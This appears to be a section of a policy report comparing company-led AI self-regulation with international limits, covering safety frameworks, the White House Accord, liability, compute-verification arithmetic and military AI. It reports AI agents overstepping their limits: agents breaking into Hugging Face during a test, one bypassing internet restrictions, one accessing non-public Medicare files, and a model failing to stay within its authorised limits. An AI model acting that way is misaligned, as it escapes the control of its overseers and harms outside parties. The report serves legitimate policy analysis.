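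## The view that developers and markets should lead

People who want developers and markets to lead doubt that public bodies could keep up with AI. They would leave decisions about testing, safeguards and release to the companies, and rely on customers, investors, auditors, insurers and courts to punish carelessness. Supporters may still think the danger is serious. Some executives who back an industry standards body also warn of catastrophe, while President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

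### The case for company-led governance

Most of the expertise is inside the companies. A developer's engineers can read the logs of a training run and stop the run the same day, whereas a government tester usually sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks, and only if the developer agrees. Even the specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute misjudged how soon a model would solve their hardest simulated network. A regulator could hire people with the right skills, but it would have to outbid the companies.

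Laws also go out of date, especially those with thresholds based on computing power. A company can rewrite its policy in a week.

Binding limits might also make a country lose its lead. An American law slows American developers but not their foreign rivals. If a rival built the dangerous system first, the danger would still exist, and the United States would have less influence over it.

Supporters add that carelessness is bad for business, since an agent that breaks into its customers' systems is hard to sell. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Investors also care about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution"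 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers rather than customers, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### The Trump administration's version

The Trump administration wants the United States to win the AI race and sees heavy regulation as a threat to that goal. In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI developers called for a slowdown, Trump said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Two weeks later, he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*).

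Trump softened his tone in November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He did not say which guardrails he would accept. In the same interview he said the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had advised the head of a large AI company to prepare for prison (Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*).

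As the administration describes it, companies are responsible for their own technology, and prosecutors deal with those who abuse that freedom. But American hacking law generally requires proof that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to establish when an AI agent has escaped from a test.

Trump also claims that China has "no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). This is an overstatement, because Chinese rules on human-like chatbots took effect in July. But those rules protect consumers, and are weak evidence that China would limit its most capable models.

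### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as attacking well-defended networks without human help, and chooses tests that would reveal it. The company then promises not to go further with a model that has that capability until it has specific safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability put it at the "Critical" level.

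Deciding in advance helps because managers choose the threshold before they have a finished product and a launch date to defend. But the same company interprets the results and can change the rules.

Anthropic's safety framework used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in a February 2026 rewrite and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead. But every developer can use this argument, and it is most tempting when competition is closest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

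### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of control.

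Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. It watches especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that enter other systems without permission. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any faults. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

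The pact creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the pact does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies may pass audits that apply quite different standards. The government gives outsiders little to compare those standards with. In August the White House declined to publish a model evaluation framework that it had reviewed with developers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

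President Biden's White House obtained voluntary promises from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The Accord goes further in one respect, because it now has a timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

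The signatories disagree about what comes next. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. According to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### A standards authority and evaluators inside the companies

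Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to agree on common methods through a private body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

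Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July as an alternative to a new federal agency. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), reports that the authority would turn the companies' existing promises into specific standards, support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. Its planners have also discussed whether it should test models itself, which is now the job of the US government's AI centre, CAISI.

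The companies first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards authority. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies now reportedly hope to launch the authority without that oversight by early 2027. Nobody has yet made public what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

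Some companies may never join an industry standards body, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel, whatever the motive. Amodei has therefore asked for a narrow exemption for safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of such requests and sees a risk that the leading firms would use the rules to keep out competitors.

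Amodei has also proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers, so they can check safety measures as work goes on. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Permanent access lets evaluators examine dangerous decisions as developers make them, which an annual audit can't do, and many of those decisions come before release. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an evaluator on site could have asked how well the company had isolated them.

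American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change course. An AI evaluator whose access depends on the developer's consent can write a worrying report but needs someone with authority to act on it.

Elon Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to find faults. They also have an incentive to exaggerate them, and a developer may hesitate to show rivals anything valuable.

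### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm that it should have prevented. In principle this suits a fast-moving technology, because legislators don't need to specify safeguards in advance. A developer that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest effective precaution itself. On 4 December, King Charles III presented industry-backed principles that include the line "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. The courts will have to decide how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers.

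Lawsuits may also restrict what a company builds next, as Florida's child safety case against OpenAI seeks to do, according to TLT (2026).

Liability provides too little deterrence against the worst disasters because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. A company worth $1.4 trillion, about the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, would have an expected loss of at most $1.4 billion. A purely financial calculation would then justify spending only about a seventh as much on precautions as the danger calls for.

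Insurance is supposed to make liability encourage caution before an accident happens. The insurer estimates the risk, charges careless companies more and may refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards. This has worked before. In the 1890s American fire insurers helped to pay for a laboratory, now known as UL, that tested electrical equipment, and manufacturers came to want its mark on their products. Those insurers had years of fire claims to learn from, but insurers today have no comparable record of epidemics started with the help of AI.

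Insurers now both cover and exclude AI losses. Since 2018, the German company Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover some losses from chatbot errors in 2025. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can absorb many small, unrelated losses more easily than claims from thousands of customers in the same week caused by a fault in one popular model.

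Nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident at a power station, so the market could not exist until Congress limited the operators' liability in 1957 and put public money behind part of the risk.

### Private auditors in state law

Some state legislators have tried to combine private expertise with legal force. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries their models caused. This would have given them a strong reason to submit to inspection. It could also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended heavily on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw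 approval from weak ones.

California's bill AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on private auditors. A developer that skips an audit required by statute breaks the law, whereas the Accord depends on its signatories keeping their promise to be audited.

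Auditors need supervision because their clients pay them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor asks for rules under the Accord, partly for the profession's sake, because careless competitors can undercut auditors who do the job properly.

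### The record of self-restraint

The events of 2026 support this view more than its critics might have expected. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

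OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law required either step, and giving up a flagship release is costly for a company.

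But the restraint mostly came late. The August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the September pause followed another containment failure. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The pauses were also short. By early December OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model it had shelved.

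In every case the developer decided when to stop, which work to stop and when it was safe enough to resume. Outsiders could see only what developers chose to disclose. A developer that quietly resumed early would have risked its reputation and perhaps a claim that it had deceived the public, but there was no specific penalty for resuming early.

The companies with the best record of restraint do not regard voluntary restraint as sufficient. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their pauses while asking for stricter rules. They have an obvious motive, since a pause does a company much less harm if its competitors have to pause too. The argument about rivals is therefore a stronger objection to voluntary restraint than to a national law, which would at least bind every American competitor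 at once.

### Does self-regulation need a regulator behind it?

FINRA is private and funded by its members, but the government backs its authority. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the American public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve its rules, oversees its work and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion normally ends the firm's business with the public. As the companies now plan it, the Standards Authority would also be private and funded by its members, but it would lack this government backing.

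| Arrangement | Who decides the rules | Who can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer | People the developer lets in | Mainly reputation |
| White House Accord | Each signatory, within four broad promises | An auditor the company hires | Mainly reputation |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Its member companies | Auditors who meet its standards | Not yet defined |
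| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | FINRA and the SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

If membership were voluntary, the authority would have the least power over the companies that most needed oversight. If it set a demanding standard, a member could leave and save money. To keep its members, it might set a standard they already met.

A government regulator can also fail. The SEC did not act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud for years while his brokerage belonged to FINRA's predecessor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July when federal backing still seemed likely, argued that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on how it was designed.

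Defenders of the private plan can answer that it need not wait for Congress, which has not yet passed a law of this kind. A working body would produce tested standards that legislators could later adopt. It might also gain some force without new legislation, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks a public promise, and large customers could refuse to buy from developers outside the scheme.

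Courts could also use its standards to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, though they would not have to treat meeting those standards as sufficient. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most owners did not yet supply such radios, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt reasonable precautions.

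This is the best available reply, and it makes the authority worth having even without federal oversight. It also relies on the state at almost every step, because judges and the Federal Trade Commission would do most of the enforcement. Their powers mostly apply after a promise is broken or someone is harmed. A regulator backing the authority could act earlier and require every American developer to join, but it could not compel a developer in China.

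## The view that only international limits can manage the risk

Governments can set rules for companies on their own territory, but a model trained in one country can hurt people in any other. A Chinese regulator, for example, could not set rules for a developer in California. People who want international limits conclude that even a strong national regulator leaves its citizens exposed to models from the country with the weakest rules. Many of them also think that severe misuse or loss of control is close. Others object mainly that a few companies in two countries are making decisions for everyone else.

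### Why national rules fall short

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. OpenAI was still testing the agent, so an Australian law on AI products probably would not have prevented the intrusion.

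A similar intrusion between rival powers could be much more dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

National precautions can also affect people abroad who have no say in them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after a report that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. According to Biometric Update, the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

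A government that accepts all this may still refuse to slow its own developers because it fears slowing alone. In a simple model, two governments each choose whether to slow down or race, and one of them scores the outcomes at 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Its choice then depends on how it scores racing while the other side slows down. If it scores that at 4, racing is better whatever the other side does, and only a penalty would change its choice.

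But a government may believe that an uncontrollable system would endanger the winner too, and so value a lead at only 2. If it thinks the other side will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Slowing down is therefore better if p is above one half. The scores are invented, but they show why advocates of international limits both warn governments about the danger and design inspections. The warnings reduce the value of a lead, and inspections make each side more confident that the other will slow down.

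### Four proposals

The least demanding proposal is a scientific panel that gives every government the same account of the evidence. It is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and leaves policy to governments. Guterres pressed for such a body on AI, and the UN now has one. The panel can narrow disagreements about facts but has no authority over developers or states.

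Another proposal is for states to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that all of them forbid. Examples are letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Bengio and Hinton, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, helped organise the appeal. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr also call for red lines in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). To enforce a ban on self-copying systems, someone would have to test whether models can copy themselves.

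That is one reason some people want an agency with inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened twelve years after Hiroshima. It tracks nuclear material, installs cameras and seals, and sends inspectors to check what states have declared. In 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested a similar agency for superintelligence. The most active advocates in 2026 are Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, and the leaders of Finland and Norway.

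The most demanding proposal is a treaty that limits the training of new models. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In 2025 their institute published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised a broader statement that year. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

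Some employees of AI companies have backed a slower pace of development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their knowledge of the work gives the letter weight, but they can't commit their own companies to slowing down, let alone rivals abroad.

### How inspectors could check a training limit

A training limit would probably cap the computing power used to train a model, measured in total operations. Computing power is easier to inspect than ideas because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and weeks or months of work.

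Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, so a treaty body could record each chip as it left the factory. Owners would then report every sale, move and disposal. The body would also need access to Chinese factories, because China is trying to build its own supply. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The count would be incomplete from the start, because companies have already sold millions of chips and American officials are investigating alleged smuggling to China.

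Next, inspectors would locate the data centres. Owners would declare where their chips are, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the factory records and visit a sample of sites. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal large undeclared sites. A treaty body would also need the data centres' customer records to identify who is using the chips, because a developer can rent computing power in another country. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules partly to stop Chinese companies from doing this.

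The chips in a declared data centre may be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to examine records of the work. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and that the developer keep the data and code used between snapshots. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they got the same weights. A developer that had hidden part of a large training run would struggle to produce a consistent history. The inspectors would need secure equipment on site, since no company or state would let them take a valuable model away.

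If the chip count showed a discrepancy, or an employee reported a secret site, another state could demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none of them used it in the convention's first 25 years. A state can also refuse an inspection. North Korea turned away an IAEA special inspection in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was a warning, but other governments still had to decide how to respond.

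Accounting for 99% of advanced chips might not be enough to enforce a ceiling of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Suppose there are 10 million such chips in the world and inspectors cannot account for 1% of them, or 100,000. If each missing chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days, which is 31 times the ceiling.

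Counting chips would therefore not be enough, but hiding 100,000 of them in one place would be difficult. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city uses. A cheat could spread the chips over many smaller sites, but that would slow the training and require more people to keep the secret.

### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

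Even if inspectors enforced a ceiling perfectly, models could still improve, because training methods keep getting more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a fixed ceiling allows three times as much effective training after one year and 81 times as much after four. At the slower rate that Bengio and colleagues estimated, 2.5 times a year, it allows about 39 times as much after four years.

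A treaty could lower the ceiling each year to cancel the gain. The table starts at 10^25 operations and uses the threefold rate. Its last column gives the number of chips, of the kind assumed above, needed to reach the lowered ceiling in 90 days.

| Years after signing | Effective training under a fixed ceiling | Ceiling that would keep capability constant | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
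| 0 | 1 × | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3 × | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 9 × | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 3 | 27 × | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 4 | 81 × | 1.2 × 10^23 | 40 |

Inspectors would look for sites that draw more than four megawatts in the first year but for a single room by the fourth, when a university or a medium-sized company could break the limit. This is the most serious technical weakness of a training treaty. It explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to restrict research as well as training, but a government can't count ideas the way it counts chips, and many scientists would resist asking permission to publish.

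The ceiling would still slow progress considerably. Suppose that, without a treaty, developers would also quadruple the computing power they use each year. Effective training would then grow twelvefold a year, or about 20,700 times in four years, compared with 81 times under a fixed ceiling. Progress in methods might also slow under the ceiling, since researchers test many of their ideas in large experiments. A training limit is therefore best seen as a way to gain several years, and its value depends on how governments and researchers use them.

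### What governments have set up

No existing international body can inspect a developer or stop a training run. The UN has its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. The Dialogue meets in May 2027, and the General Assembly will hold an informal discussion on 15 December 2026 to build support for it.

Government institutes that test AI compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so that a result from one country means the same in another. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with the United States, the UK, the European Union, Japan and Kenya among its founding members. China was not a founding member, and in 2025 it proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states have since founded. Two organisations can reach more countries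 than one, but they could also develop incompatible standards, each backed by a different great power.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* during the UN's annual meeting in September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, along with the European Commission. The signatories asked developers to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They said UN members should consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

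A few days later, Balakrishnan proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves detailed limits to later agreements. His models were the UN's telecommunications agency for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting talks on such a convention. Biometric Update notes that the convention would still have to settle whether countries must accept one another's test results and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

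France instead brought companies into the agreement. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, at a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six countries that signed (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

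According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit independent evaluators and maintain ways to shut their systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

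The Élysée announced no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it lacked means of enforcement. A public repository could still be useful, because outsiders could compare developers' results with those of independent testers and see who had published nothing.

### The US-China incident channel

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two countries would matter more than one among any number of other countries. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

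*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Both governments confirmed the plan afterwards. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which describe a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House statement referred to "SI", for super intelligence, while the Chinese statement used only "AI".

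The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two presidents.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, an American official could call Beijing, explain the accident, identify the servers involved and say when the company would shut them down. Chinese engineers could check some of this. Without a call, Beijing would have to guess at the cause, and it might retaliate. The channel would be less useful if either side suspected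 the other of passing off deliberate attacks as accidents.

The channel's value depends on details that the September statements left out. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked who would sit at each end and what would count as an incident. An incident might be a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

The Shenzhen meeting was the obvious occasion to settle these details. It lasted about an hour on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

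The meeting produced few public results. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

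None of these accounts answers Wu's questions about the channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Military AI

Civilian schemes mostly leave out the armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the General Assembly kept military uses out of the UN panel's mandate. The same exception in a treaty limiting AI training would be a serious weakness, because an army could train a model forbidden to companies.

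Bessent's announcement may therefore be the most important result from Shenzhen. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That goes further than President Biden and Xi went in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do.

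The amount of human involvement matters because modern targeting is so fast. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and both the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems there and in Gaza, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by The Guardian. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Human approval can become a formality at that pace, even if planners chose many of the targets in advance and divided the work among many officers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions remain with people.

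The UN has held talks for more than a decade on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Governments agreed instead to work on possible rules by 2028, without deciding whether those rules would be legally binding.

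The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. American delegates were more willing to look for a compromise. According to Antena 3, they mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but hesitated to accept a binding treaty. China signalled support for a new protocol or openness to one, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement, so the dispute did not simply divide democracies from their rivals.

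The meeting's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, but Tegmark complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want governments to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions got a treaty this way in 2008. It came quickly because no opponent could veto it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could stigmatise the weapons and bind many armies, though probably not those furthest ahead.

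### Will rivals agree?

The case against international limits is that the leading powers do not want them. At the APEC summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A leading country has little reason to give up its lead, and the country behind it may see a freeze as a way to keep it behind. China could reasonably see the new American chip restrictions, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, as evidence of that aim. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

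Inspections are another obstacle, because inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how a company trains its models or what an intelligence agency uses them for. Balakrishnan, who wants a convention, admits that countries do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology. He would start with comparable tests and reports of incidents that cross borders, which require much less trust than opening a data centre to inspectors.

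Rivals have limited dangerous weapons before, though, and inspections helped. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, and they eliminated nearly 2,700, with inspectors from each side watching the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement without verification may be worse than none, since honest states would obey the limits while others cheated.

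The missile treaty is an imperfect precedent. Missiles have no civilian use, and a destroyed missile leaves nothing to copy. AI chips also run hospital software and search engines, and a finished model can be copied onto a few storage drives. These differences make an AI treaty harder to enforce, but they don't make mutual restraint irrational. In the model of two racing governments, restraint depends on how dangerous each side thinks the technology is and whether it can check on the other. American and Chinese leaders have moved a little toward treating AI as dangerous, at least in their public statements about human control, but they have done almost nothing to enable each side to check on the other.

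Liao expects fatal mistakes by military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather governments work out now how such an error could start or prolong a war.

### What middle powers could do

LaForge and Orr think other countries can act without the agreement of the United States or China. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union are large markets, and together they could require all developers, including American and Chinese ones, to accept testing before release and independent audits as a condition of selling there. A developer that had met the standard abroad would have less reason to oppose it at home. PYMNTS reports that LaForge and Orr want middle powers to prepare a common programme for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. These countries could also share laboratories and a system for monitoring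 incidents.

The plan would work only if the coalition held together. A developer could threaten to withhold its best model from the first country to impose the rule, and that country's companies would then have to compete without it. Its hospitals and banks might also lose a tool for finding flaws in their software. The threat would be much less convincing if 30 countries imposed the rule at once. But India and Japan did not sign the September call, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

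The members would also have to recognise one another's tests, or each developer would face dozens of separate examinations. A narrow rule would be easier to agree on. In a paper discussed by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes extra duties only where a model has serious cyber capability and there is a foreseeable way for it to cause harm. Burnham wants AI to be a central topic when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, so the British government could use that role to promote a common standard.

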